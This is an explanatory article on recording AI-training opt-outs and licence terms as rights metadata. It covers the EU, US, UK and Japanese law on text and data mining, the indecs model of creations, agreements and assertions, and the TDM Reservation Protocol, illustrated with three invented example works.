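# Rights metadata for AI training data: recording opt-outs and licence terms in the indecs model

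## Training data, copyright and the right to opt out

Rights metadata is structured information about who controls the rights in a creative work and what other people may do with it. Publishers, record companies and libraries have kept such records for decades, mainly to sell or lend works and pay the people entitled to a share. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train models on text, images and sound that they copy in bulk, much of it from the web. They could also use good records to find out which works the owners have withheld from training, which ones come with a licence, and on what terms. The indecs framework, which a European project published in 2000, is a general model for writing such records, and several standards in publishing and music build on it.

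Metadata is information about a thing. A bookseller's catalogue entry, with its title, author, price and ISBN, is metadata about a book. The rights part of the entry may sit in a publisher's database, inside an e-book file, or on the website that hosts the text. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that an opt-out from AI training on the web is in practice either a metadata tag or a line in a robots.txt file, the plain text file in which a website lists what automated visitors may fetch.

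### How a training corpus is made

A training corpus is the collection of processed works on which a developer trains a model. For text, the process starts with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages and follows the links on them. Many developers begin with the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose crawls Lawenda describes as the main source of web data for AI training, and add books, code and collections they have paid for. Extraction software then removes menus, advertising and markup from each page and keeps the main text. This step can also remove a notice in the page header. Because the same article may appear on hundreds of sites, the software then removes duplicates, and the copy it keeps may not be the one with the best information attached. Filters discard spam, unwanted languages and pages that score badly for quality. The remaining text is split into short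 fragments. The training program has the model predict each fragment from the ones before it, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, to make the next prediction slightly better.

Copyright law is relevant because most of these steps make copies. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, wrote that training usually requires copying works into a data set, formatting them and processing them, which is generally illegal unless an exemption applies. The exemptions and the status of the works differ greatly between countries.

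### Four kinds of work

By default, a work is under copyright with all rights reserved. A novel, a news report or a forum post is protected from the moment someone writes it down, even if it is unregistered and has no copyright notice, and the protection usually lasts until seventy years after the author's death. Because owners need not register, no country has a complete list of protected works and their owners, which is a large part of why people record rights metadata.

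An openly licensed work is still in copyright, but its owner has given everyone permission in advance to use it on certain conditions. Under CC BY-SA, a standard licence drafted by the non-profit organisation Creative Commons, anyone may copy and adapt the work provided that they credit its source and release any adaptation under the same licence (the "share-alike" condition). Someone who ignores the conditions loses the permission, and the ordinary copyright rules apply to them again.

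Once a work is out of copyright, anyone may copy it for any purpose, and nobody holds a right to reserve. A "no AI training" notice on the bare text of a Victorian novel therefore has no effect under copyright law, though it may have force as a term in a website's contract with its visitors.

"Free to read" describes only access. A newspaper without a paywall, a personal blog, a Victorian novel on a library's website and a pirated thriller on a file-sharing site are all free to read, but their legal positions have little in common. People who refer loosely to "publicly available data" often treat access as permission without noticing.

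### The European rule

Opt-outs have their clearest legal force in the European Union, under the 2019 Copyright Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/790*, 2019), which member states have to write into their national law. The directive defines text and data mining (TDM) as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Under Article 4, member states must let people copy works for mining if they have lawful access to them, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. This permission does not apply where the use has been "expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner". For online content, the article gives machine-readable means as an example, and the directive's explanatory recitals mention metadata by name. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European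 Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) leaves it to the EU's Court of Justice to decide exactly which reservations are valid.

Article 4 reverses the usual copyright default by allowing mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner expressly reserves the right. A work can therefore carry an "all rights reserved" notice on its first page and still need a separate, express statement about mining before its owner can keep a commercial developer out. In the debate over AI training, that statement is called a "reservation" or an "opt-out". The recitals count works made freely available to the public online as lawfully accessible, but the developer must still look for a reservation.

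Even in the EU, an opt-out does not bind everyone. Article 3 of the directive gives research organisations, including universities, and cultural heritage institutions a separate exception for scientific research, which Article 4 does not affect. Under the recitals, these bodies may bring in private partners, but an organisation over which a company has decisive influence does not count as a research organisation. A publisher can therefore opt out of mining by a commercial laboratory but cannot stop a university from mining the same book for scientific research through its library subscription.

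It is unclear whether training a model counts as "mining" under the directive. Legislators adopted it in 2019, before the arrival of chatbots, and its definition of mining does not mention training. The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice began when Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges), gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), a press release in Spanish, reports his view that the mining exception covers, as a rule, the training of large language models.

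This answer is weaker than it appears, because Szpunar's main advice was that the Court should decline the training questions as hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. He addressed the merits for completeness, and Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges take his main advice, their judgment will leave the training question open. Most of what he would have them decide concerns a different use of works, in which a chatbot composes answers from articles it has just retrieved from the web.

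The second half of the European rule is in the AI Act of 2024. Article 53(1)(c), quoted in full on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, like the ones behind chatbots). These providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and complying with reservations under Article 4(3) of the directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The next point requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers who release their models as open source are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

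The two provisions are enforced differently. A publisher can sue for infringement in a national court if a developer ignores its reservation. The EU's AI Office supervises the duty in Article 53(1)(c), has had enforcement powers since August 2026, and can act without a complaint from a publisher. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail of the duty. The Act is also meant to reach further outside the EU. According to *Recital 106*, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply, wherever the copying for training took place. But a recital only guides interpretation and creates no duty on its own. Whether EU copyright can reach training done abroad is one of the questions that Szpunar treats as hypothetical.

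In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that found the existing framework insufficient, and the European Commission has replied that it is preparing a review of the directive, including the mining exceptions. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out as a middle way. Biga estimates that by 2035 it would preserve €942 billion of additional EU output that would be lost under a rule requiring prior permission. The estimate assumes that such a rule would slow AI development substantially, which is most of what the two sides disagree about, so it should not carry much weight. Biga's narrower point is harder to dismiss. An opt-out saves developers from having to ask permission for every work, but only if a machine can tell, with little room for doubt, whether a work carries a valid reservation, so the case for the European rule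 depends on the quality of the metadata.

### The position elsewhere

The United States has no statutory mining exception or statutory opt-out. Courts instead apply the fair use defence case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the defence for training on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that each decision depended on the evidence in its own case, and that the judge in *Bartz* considered Anthropic's library of pirated copies separately from the training.

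The first appeals court ruling went the other way. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a rival search engine. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, and the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's view that they have copyright at all. *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, notes that Ross's product did not generate new content. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges were careful to say that this was not a generative AI case.

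The larger test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. American courts had not settled the question by early November, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

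However those cases end, a reservation will not have the legal effect in the United States that it has in Europe. If training on a book is fair use, the owner's objection cannot stop it, and if it is not, the developer needed permission whether or not the owner objected. An opt-out is therefore mostly a request, though it can still matter legally, for instance as part of a contract that a website's visitors have accepted, or as evidence that the owner sells licences and so has a market to lose.

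The United Kingdom left the EU without adopting Article 4. Its own exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, covers text and data analysis only for non-commercial research. A company that copies protected works for training in Britain therefore needs a licence, and the owner does not need to opt out. The government had proposed replacing this with a European-style opt-out. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the culture committee notes that this has not been the government's preferred option since 18 March 2026, and complains that ministers have yet to set out an alternative. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In response, the government promised in August to look at best practice on transparency as part of a review.

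British law protects copyright owners less when the copying happens abroad. In 2025 the High Court rejected a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, that Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, had infringed its copyright in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* covers the agency's attempt to overturn that ruling in the Court of Appeal.

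Japan is the most permissive of the four. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone, including companies, use a work for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the ideas or feelings it expresses. The use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The article has no mechanism for reserving rights, so a notice against training is only a request there as well, except perhaps where ignoring it would help to show such harm.

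The same line in a robots.txt file can be a legal reservation of rights against a company that trains in Poland but only a request to one that trains in California or Japan. For a company that trains in Britain, it adds little to the legal default. A record that said only "no AI training" would omit where the training takes place, which determines the opt-out's legal effect.

### Three works

The first of three invented examples is a recent novel in translation, whose publisher has reserved the right to use it for AI training. The author and the translator both wrote the text that readers buy, and each has a copyright. The publisher controls certain rights by contract, perhaps only for some countries and formats. A commercial developer in the EU who respects the reservation will either leave the novel out or work out whom to ask for a licence.

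Another example is an encyclopedia article under CC BY-SA. Dozens of volunteers may have written it, each with a copyright in their own contribution. None of them has opted out, but their licence requires credit and share-alike. It is not obvious what happens to those conditions when a developer copies the article under Article 4, which permits the copying whether or not the developer accepts the licence.

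The third is a modern scan of a book whose copyright expired long ago. A library photographed the pages and used software to turn them into searchable text. The old text is free for any use, but a new introduction in the same volume would not be. The library's website may also have a blanket rule against AI crawlers, which would cover the book even though nobody has a copyright in the old text to reserve.

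For each of these works, two questions matter. Can someone with the authority to do so record its status and terms in a form that a developer's software will find, read and follow? And once the developer has trained a model on the work, does anything in that record still apply to the weights or the people who use them?

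## The indecs model of works, deals and claims

In the late 1990s, record companies, book publishers, film producers and collecting societies (which license works and collect royalties for many owners at once) kept separate databases of who owned what, each with its own vocabulary. Rust (1998), in *Metadata*, expected the internet to push these organisations into a single market. A publisher might sell downloads of its biographies of musicians with photographs, songs and film clips attached. It would need a licence for each clip and for the underlying composition, and the offer might no longer be valid if any of those rights changed hands. Nobody could check this by hand for every small sale, but computers could if records kept their meaning when they passed from one industry to another.

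The indecs project ("interoperability of data in e-commerce systems") tried to make this possible between November 1998 and March 2000. The DOI Foundation's *The indecs Framework* lists its backers as the European Community's Info 2000 programme and organisations representing music, rights, text publishing, authors and libraries. The foundation, which was one of them, runs the Digital Object Identifier (DOI) system, best known for its permanent links to journal articles. According to CORDIS's *Indecs sets seven goals for 1999* (1999), a notice on the European Commission's research site, the project promised a data model for trade in intellectual property, a way of mapping other metadata schemes to it and proposals for formal standards. Rust and Bide summarised the technical results in *The &lt;indecs&gt; metadata framework* (June 2000). Godfrey Rust worked for Muze, a supplier of data about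 music and other entertainment, and Mark Bide for EDItEUR, the standards organisation of the book trade.

### People, stuff and deals

The framework starts from three sentences: "People make stuff. People use stuff. People do deals about stuff." Rust and Bide use "commerce" to include deals in which no money changes hands, such as a library's arrangement to give its readers free access. The DOI Foundation says the framework can describe copyrighted, open source and freely available material. The novel, the encyclopedia article and the scanned Victorian book can therefore all go into the same kind of record.

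The formal terms for people, stuff and deals are party, creation and transaction. A party is anyone who plays a part in making, using or trading something. Because the definition depends only on what a party does, Rust and Bide can list John Williams, Marilyn Monroe, the London Philharmonic Orchestra and Mickey Mouse together as performers. A creation is the output of creative activity. The term "creation" came from the collecting societies, and Rust liked it because it had none of the legal associations of "work". A transaction is an event that determines or records how someone uses, or may use, a thing.

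Legal terms form a separate layer. Rust and Bide leave the definition of words such as "performance" to treaties and national law. In this layer, only a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that can hold rights, owns anything. A record can list a pen name as the party who wrote a novel, but the copyright belongs to the person behind the name.

Anything that somebody has identified is an "entity", whether it is a party, a creation or a deal, and every entity can have five kinds of attribute. Take the e-book edition of the translated novel. Its title and ISBN are labels. Several books may share a title, but an identifier such as an ISBN has to be unique within its own system. Its length is a quantity, a number that needs a measure such as pages or megabytes. Its language is a quality, a feature of the edition itself. "E-book" is a type, a group the edition belongs to. A role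 is the part it plays in relation to something else, such as being the source of an audiobook.

The five kinds let a computer fall back on a more general term when it does not recognise a specific one. Rust and Bide's example is a height of 15 centimetres, which still makes sense, with some loss of information, as a distance or a dimension. Similarly, a music database with no field for translators could still record a translator as a contributor. Each term in the framework's dictionary also has a number (creation is 94, agreement is 23), so two systems with different words for the same thing can point to one definition.

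### Works, performances, products and copies

The same content can exist at four levels, which Rust and Bide call abstraction, expression, manifestation and item. Rust's example from 1998 is *A Day in the Life*. The song John Lennon and Paul McCartney wrote is an abstraction, which nobody can see or touch. The Beatles' performance of it at a particular time and place is an expression. The CD EMI released is a manifestation, a product that exists in many identical copies, and the disc on somebody's shelf is an item.

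Different people usually own the rights at different levels. On a compilation CD of twenty tracks, composers and their publishers have rights in the songs, performers and several record companies have rights in the recorded performances, and one company owns the product. These rights also vary by country and expire at different times. A metadata record that names only X as owner of the rights in the CD is almost certain to contain an error. Rust and Bide therefore think effective rights management is impossible without distinguishing these levels.

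The scheme suits music better than books. An expression is a performance, and Rust and Bide do not generally count writing as one, so a novel normally goes straight from abstraction to manifestation. Their definition of a manifestation, an artefact in which someone has fixed an expression, does not quite cover this, though the accompanying text widens it to include abstractions. An audiobook fits better, because the narrator's reading is an expression in which the narrator may have rights. Libraries use the same words differently. In their model, FRBR, a translation is an expression of the original work. The DOI Foundation considers the two models broadly compatible but advises care in combining them, and anyone merging a publisher's records with a library's needs to take that care.

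It is also hard to say when a new version becomes a new work. Rust and Bide leave this to editors, traders and, in the last resort, judges. Their one firm rule is that the record must identify a translation as a distinct creation if its rights differ from those in the original, as they almost always will.

### Events and situations

Rust and Bide start from events, whereas most catalogues start from a thing and attach facts to it, such as an author, a date and a publisher. Each event has at least one agent, who acts. It may also have inputs that existed beforehand, outputs that it creates or changes, and a context, usually a time and place.

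Suppose one person writes a book and another illustrates it, both in England in 1999. A single event can record this. If the publisher also wants to record that the writer worked in Manchester from March to August and the illustrator finished in Nottingham in October, it needs two events, because every input, output, time and place in an event must apply to every agent in it. Both events can then become inputs to the larger event of making the book. The rule stops a record from implying that the illustrator contributed to the text, an error that could affect who has to be paid.

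Using an existing creation to make a new one is a transforming event. The translator of a novel, for example, is both a user of the old text and a contributor to the new one.

A situation is a state of affairs that lasts for a time and, unlike an event, has no output. Writing a novel is an event, and the author's ownership of the copyright afterwards is a situation. This makes records easier to update. If the e-book rights pass from one publisher to another, a clerk adds an event without changing the description of the novel.

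### Ownership, agreements and offers

A rights statement is a situation in which a party owns or controls a specific right in a specific creation for a given place and time. Software can sometimes draft one from descriptive data. For example, if A composed a piece, A probably owns the copyright in it in a given country. Rust and Bide accept such statements only as provisional, because A may have composed the piece as an employee or sold the copyright the next day.

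Rights then pass from one party to another by agreement, which in indecs is any accord between two or more parties, written or not. The term covers a licence for a single download and even a statute's original grant of copyright, which Rust and Bide treat as an agreement between the creator and the nation. The model includes agreements whether or not a court would enforce them. An agreement is also distinct from a paper contract, because one document may contain the terms of many agreements.

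An agreement can permit something, prohibit something, require something (typically payment) or transfer a right. It must contain at least one permission, prohibition or transfer, so an obligation to pay is not by itself an agreement in this sense. A party can also keep a right while permitting another party to grant permissions, which is how literary agents and many collecting societies work.

Permissions and prohibitions describe events in the same form as records of past events. A licence might allow a school to make up to ten copies of any of a hundred works over three years, and a later log might record that the school made four copies of one of them. Since both have an agent, an input, an output and a context, software can check whether the copying stayed within the licence. Software could in principle check an AI developer's download logs against its licence in the same way.

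An offer is an event in which a party makes known the terms on which it would agree to something. Rust and Bide give it one sentence in their chapter on rights transactions, but Rust had discussed it more fully in 1998. A supermarket shopper can see that a packet of tea is for sale and at what price, and does not need to negotiate. Rust thought that most online trade in creations would have to work like this, with owners publishing standard terms and users choosing among them. However, a trader can offer only what it controls or has permission to pass on.

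### Claims and the people who make them

Any of these records may be false, by mistake or on purpose. The framework handles this with assertions, which are events in which a party claims that something is true. The claim can cover anything from a book's page count to a set of agreements. The party also states how sure it is, typically by choosing true, probable, possible or false. A seller of a right can attach an assertion that they own it, or point back through a chain of earlier agreements to one that somebody has vouched for.

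Any number of parties can make assertions about the same fact, and the framework has no procedure for choosing between them. The four degrees show how confident the party making the assertion is, not how strong the evidence is, so a careless owner can mark everything "true". The record does name the party responsible for each assertion.

This also explains why Rust and Bide define an item of metadata as "a relationship that someone claims to exist between two entities". The usual definition, "data about data", leaves out the person making the claim. Under the indecs definition, "Penguin controls the e-book rights" is incomplete until we know whether it came from Penguin, a rival or an old bookseller's catalogue.

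Rust and Bide set out four principles for good metadata, and concede that in practice few schemes meet any of them fully.

- Unique identification: every entity should have an identifier that is unique within a known system. In 2000 the main content industries had no standard identifiers for creators and publishers, and no copyright community had one for licences, which Rust and Bide called "crippling". Progress was slow. According to Paskin (2006), in *Identifier Interoperability*, experts who met in London in late 2005 knew of only one standard identifier for licences, and it covered only musical works.
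- Functional granularity: it should be possible to identify a part or version whenever someone needs to tell it apart. A publisher does not have to number every chapter of a novel, but must have a way to do so if it licenses one chapter separately. The same goes for the new introduction in the scanned Victorian book.
- Designated authority: the record should securely identify whoever made each claim.
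- Appropriate access: people should be able to see the metadata on which they depend, while those who do not depend on it should not see what is confidential. A publisher can disclose that it controls the British rights to a novel and keep the price and expiry date private.

Earlier drafts included another principle, application independence: that metadata should not depend on any particular technology. Rust and Bide dropped it from the list because nobody could foresee every technical difference at the start, and the people connecting two systems would have to resolve those differences. The DOI Foundation's *Principles of the INDECS Model* still includes it.

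### The translated novel in the model

Suppose the author of the translated novel wrote it in Polish and a London publisher has published it in English. The model separates four creations that a bookshop would treat as one.

| Creation | Level | How it came into being | Who has rights in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish text | Abstraction | The author wrote it | The author |
| English text | Abstraction, distinct from the Polish one | The translator made it from the Polish text, in a transforming event | The translator, alongside the author, whose rights in the original continue |
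| E-book | Manifestation, with its own ISBN | The publisher combined the English text with a cover and a file format | The publisher, to the extent that its agreements allow |
| One reader's copy | Item | The reader downloaded it | The reader has only the permissions in the e-book's licence |

The rights in the right-hand column depend on three agreements. In the first, the author transfers to the publisher the right to publish an English translation in Britain and Ireland, in print and as an e-book, for ten years, and requires a royalty. The translator's agreement permits the publisher to use the English text in the same formats, and requires a fee and a credit on the title page. The reader's agreement permits reading the file on the reader's own devices and prohibits passing it to anyone else.

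The publisher's rights statement follows from the agreements with the author and the translator. The publisher can state that it controls the e-book rights in the English text in Britain and Ireland until a certain date, but not that it owns "the book", because an American publisher may have the same rights in the United States and the author may have sold the German translation rights to someone else.

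An AI developer that wants a licence might start with the e-book's ISBN. It then has to follow the record to the English text and from there to the Polish one, checking at each step who controls the right to copy for training. If neither the author's contract nor the translator's mentions this use, the publisher cannot show from these records that it controls the right. The publisher can still claim that it does, and the author's agent can claim that it doesn't. A database could hold both claims, each marked "true".

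### What the framework leaves out

Rust and Bide wrote a reference model for designing systems, and explicitly did not specify how to deliver metadata or convert it between formats. A developer who accepted every definition in the document would still not know where to look for a record of the novel, what file format to expect or what to do if the record was missing. The model also does not oblige anyone to disclose the terms of a deal.

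They also took no position on whether any given right or practice is good. They considered rights management as important to a library that relies on fair use as to an owner who wants payment. The framework therefore cannot help decide whether training on copyrighted books should need permission. It can only record that a law permits the training or that an owner objects.

The dictionary at the end of the June 2000 document has no term for data mining or for training a machine. Its nearest equivalents are "using event", which covers any use, and "transforming event". A publisher who wanted to prohibit only training would therefore have had to define the act and persuade everyone who read the record to accept the definition.

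Some of the people behind indecs soon set out to fill part of this gap. The project had not completed its work on rights vocabulary, according to the fact sheet in Cover Pages' *&lt;indecs&gt;2rdd Consortium* (2002). In 2001 the DOI Foundation paid for a feasibility study of a rights data dictionary, a shared list of precise meanings for the verbs in licences. A consortium that came to include record and film industry associations then developed the dictionary. In December 2001 MPEG, the standards group best known for audio and video compression, chose the consortium's design from nine proposals as its starting point. The &lt;indecs&gt;rdd Consortium's *&lt;indecs&gt;rdd White Paper* (2002) distinguishes the dictionary, which fixes what "print" or "copy" means, from a rights expression language, the computer code in which someone writes a licence using those words.

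ISO (2004) published the dictionary as part of MPEG-21, a set of standards for distributing digital media. By 2005 it had about 2,000 terms, most of which existed to hold its structure together and allow additions, according to Barlas's *MPEG-21 Rights Data Dictionary* (2005). Fourteen terms described acts that a licence could permit, such as playing, adapting, installing and deleting, but none described training. In *ISO/IEC 21000-6 (MPEG-21 Rights Data Dictionary) launched* (2006), the International DOI Foundation announced a public website where anyone could look up terms and propose new ones.

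Adding a term for training could have changed what owners had already agreed to, because the dictionary arranged its terms in a hierarchy. Under ISO's rules, a licence to modify a file also covers moving, enlarging and reducing it, even if the licence mentions none of these, because "modify" is their only parent term. If somebody had registered "train" with "modify" as its only parent, existing licences to modify would also have become licences to train. A second parent would have prevented this. ISO withdrew the standard on 20 October 2025, so the question no longer arises for it.

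The framework's other main descendants are still in use. Dublin Core's *indecs Framework*, an entry in a directory of metadata standards, names the DOI data model, ONIX and DDEX, and the DOI Foundation's *Underlying Ontology* confirms the first. Publishers use ONIX to send information about their books to retailers and libraries. EDItEUR, which maintains ONIX, said in the Contecs:DD Consortium's *ISO Publication of the MPEG Rights Data Dictionary Standard, ISO/IEC 21000-6* (2004) that ONIX terms were "entirely consistent" with the rights data dictionary. DDEX, a non-profit organisation, writes the message formats that music companies and streaming services use to exchange data. Its standards treat the musical work, the recording and the release separately, partly because different kinds of company usually own the rights in each. Rust and Bide make the same argument about the CD. Both ONIX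 and DDEX have since added codes that deal with AI.

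## Writing an opt-out, a licence and a free work as records

A training licence is easy to write in indecs, although the model has no standard term for "training". Suppose the London publisher of the translated novel lets an AI company copy the English text for training over three years, for a fee, provided that the company does not pass its copies to anyone else. The record would contain one agreement between two parties, with a permission to copy, a requirement to pay and a prohibition on distribution. It attaches the time and place of signing to the agreement and those of copying to the permission, so it can describe a deal signed in London for training in Poland until 2029. As Rust and Bide note, an agreement only implies that the granter has the authority to make it, so a careful buyer would also ask for an assertion.

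An opt-out is harder to record because only one party makes it. The indecs framework defines a prohibition as something that an agreement forbids, and an agreement needs at least two parties. A publisher who puts "no AI training" on a website has not agreed anything with anyone, so indecs has no ready-made way to record the notice. The closest structures it has are an assertion, an event that ends a legal permission, and an offer.

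### Three ways to write an opt-out

An assertion needs only one party, so the publisher could assert that AI companies are prohibited from training on the novel. But a prohibition exists only as part of an agreement, and the publisher could not say which one. The degrees of certainty don't fit either, because reserving a right changes the publisher's legal position, as resigning from a job changes an employee's, and is not a claim that could be true or false. Assertions become useful once the publisher has reserved the right. A bookseller can then assert in its database that the publisher did so, and may be mistaken.

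The indecs model treats law as an agreement. Rust and Bide do not discuss exceptions to copyright, but by the same logic Article 4 of the EU directive is a standing permission. The publisher's reservation is then an event, which needs only one agent, and it ends that permission for the novel. The same event ends no permission under American or Japanese law, because no permission there depends on the owner's silence. It also leaves the separate research permission in Article 3 in place.

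It is not quite accurate, though, to say that the reservation ends the permission. Article 4 applies only if the owner has not reserved the use, so if the publisher reserved it on the day of publication, the permission never covered the novel. A more exact record would limit the permission to the class of works that are lawfully accessible and have no valid reservation. Rust and Bide allow such classes, and the reservation would take the novel out of this one. The practical drawback is that somebody has to write a record of each country's law and keep it up to date, since the publisher's record means little without it.

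An offer also needs only one party, and it gives a developer the most useful information, which is whom to ask and on what terms. But an offer does not remove a permission the law already gives. If a publisher advertises a training licence for a book at £500 and nowhere reserves the right, a developer in Poland can copy the book under Article 4 without paying. An owner who refuses to license on any terms has no offer to record.

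The ending event is therefore the best record of the opt-out. An owner who is willing to sell a licence can add an offer, and other people can repeat the opt-out in their own databases as assertions, each with the name of whoever makes it.

### Records for the three works

The records below are examples with invented parties and dates. Their fields are the roles in Rust and Bide's model. In the example of the novel, the publisher's contracts cover Britain and Ireland and do not mention training.

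| Field | Reservation | Offer | Assertion of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | London publisher | London publisher | London publisher |
| Input | English text; permission to mine under Irish law | English text | Rights statement: the publisher controls the right to copy the English text for mining in Ireland |
| Output | The Irish permission does not cover the English text | Possible agreement: permission to copy for training; requirements to pay and to obtain written consent | None |
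| Context | London, 1 March 2026 | London, 1 March 2026 | London, 1 March 2026 |
| Certainty | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probable |

Writing out the record reveals two weaknesses that a "no AI training" notice does not show. Ireland is the only country in the contracts where Article 4 applies, so a developer training in Poland would have to look for a reservation by whoever controls the English text there. And when its contracts do not mention training, the publisher can honestly enter "probable" at most.

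The encyclopedia article needs only an offer.

| Field | Offer |
|---|---|
| Agents | The volunteers who wrote the article |
| Input | The text of the article |
| Possible permission | Anyone may copy and adapt the text, anywhere |
| Possible requirements | Credit the source; offer any adaptation to everyone under the same licence |
| Context | The date on which each volunteer published their contribution |
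| Reservation | None on record |

CC BY-SA is an offer to everyone, and an agreement is formed whenever somebody accepts it. The share-alike condition fits the indecs model because Rust and Bide allow an agreement to require any event, "including a reciprocal agreement". The record cannot impose that condition on a developer who copies under Article 4 and so does not need the licence. Under version 4.0 of the licence, users need not comply with its terms where a copyright exception covers what they do. Even for someone who relies on the licence, the condition applies only to adaptations, and no choice of fields in the record can settle whether a trained model is an adaptation of the article.

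The scanned book needs a record for each part.

| Creation | Owner | Period | Effect of the library's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian text | The author, then the author's heirs | Ended in 1945 | None |
| Page scans | The library ("true", according to the library); nobody ("true", according to a reader) | In dispute | None, unless the library has a right in the scans |
| New introduction | The editor | Until seventy years after the editor's death | Effective only if the editor authorised it |

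Indecs has no entry for "free of rights", and a rights statement must have an owner. But indecs treats a rights statement as a situation, which can end, so an end date can record that the copyright has expired. This is better than deleting the statement, because a missing statement could equally mean that nobody had checked.

The library can also claim rights in the scans, whether or not the law gives it any. EU copyright protects only an author's own intellectual creation, and a straightforward photograph of a printed page involves little creativity. The library may have a better argument for its collection as a whole, because Article 4 also covers extraction from databases. EU law gives the maker of a database a separate right, and a library that had invested heavily in assembling thousands of scans might have such a right to reserve. That right would not take the words of a single Victorian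 novel out of the public domain.

### The TDM Reservation Protocol

The closest existing format to these records is the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which a community group at the web standards body W3C wrote specifically for Article 4. *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (Le Meur, 2024) sets out the final version, which is not an official W3C standard. The protocol has a flag, set to 1 if the owner reserves mining rights and 0 if not, and an optional link to a policy with the owner's licence terms. A publisher can put both in a file on its web server, in the header that the server sends with each page, or inside a web page, an EPUB e-book or a PDF.

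The policy is written in ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language), a W3C vocabulary for permissions and duties. It must have the type "Offer", name an "assigner" with contact details such as an email address, and contain a permission to mine. The definition of "mine" is almost the same as in the directive. The owner can attach a duty to obtain consent or to pay, and can limit the permission to research or to other purposes. The policy should not contain a prohibition, because the flag has already reserved the right.

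In indecs terms, the policy is an offer, the assigner is its agent and the duties are requirements. The flag is a reservation event without an agent or a date. A developer who finds only the value 1 in a PDF cannot tell from it who reserved the right, when, or for which country. The flag therefore does not meet Rust and Bide's principle of designated authority, which matters if the developer wants to challenge the reservation.

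The running examples show other limits. A flag in a PDF covers every page, so the library would have to split the file to reserve the new introduction and leave the Victorian text free. Neither flag value suits the encyclopedia article. With a flag of 0, mining software should ignore any policy, so the credit and share-alike conditions would be lost. A flag of 1 would record a reservation that the volunteers never made. An offer to license also need not include a price. In Le Meur's example of a paid licence, the user must compensate the owner but has to write to find out how much.

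The format also has no term for AI training, only for mining in general. In November 2025, W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* suggested keeping the flag and the link as they are and adding purposes to the ODRL policy. A publisher could then reserve mining with the flag and use the policy to permit it for every purpose except AI training, or to permit training with a duty to obtain consent first. E-books already on sale would not need to change, because each contains only a link to the policy, which the publisher can edit. If the link breaks, mining software must treat the terms as unknown, and the reservation stands.

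The weak point is that the new purposes would come from a vocabulary that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has not finished. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a separate training opt-out in October 2026, while the standards work was still under way. TDMRep's developers had left open whether to wait for the IETF or seek their own standard through ISO.

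TDMRep is rare on the open web. In Lawenda's survey of 3.4 million sites in five countries, it was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any country. W3C's presentation lists large trade and academic publishers, newspapers and e-book distributors among its adopters. Both can be true because one academic publisher may host millions of articles, and Lawenda surveyed websites, not e-books.

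### Silence, conflicts and withdrawals

If an owner says nothing, commercial mining is allowed in the EU but not in Britain, so indecs is right not to give a missing record a default meaning. TDMRep likewise distinguishes a flag set to "0" from an unset one. A 0 means the owner lets anyone mine without asking, and a developer in London could rely on that. If the flag is unset, the developer can rely only on local law. Any value other than 0 or 1 counts as unset, so a publisher who enters "yes" has not reserved any rights under the protocol.

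The absence of an opt-out is also poor evidence of what owners want. A commenter on one analysis of the Hamburg case pointed out that most of the web was online before the opt-out rules existed, and so has no machine-readable reservation. For example, the author of a blog abandoned in 2009 did not choose to allow mining by leaving out an opt-out.

Indecs stores conflicting claims without choosing between them, whereas TDMRep settles conflicts by location. A value in the server's response overrides the site-wide file, and a value inside a page, EPUB or PDF overrides both, while a missing value changes nothing. If a bookseller's site reserves everything but the publisher has put a 0 in the e-book, the 0 applies. This will often be the right result, because the publisher usually knows more about the book than the bookseller does. But the rule considers only location, not authority, so anyone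 who can edit the file can override everyone else.

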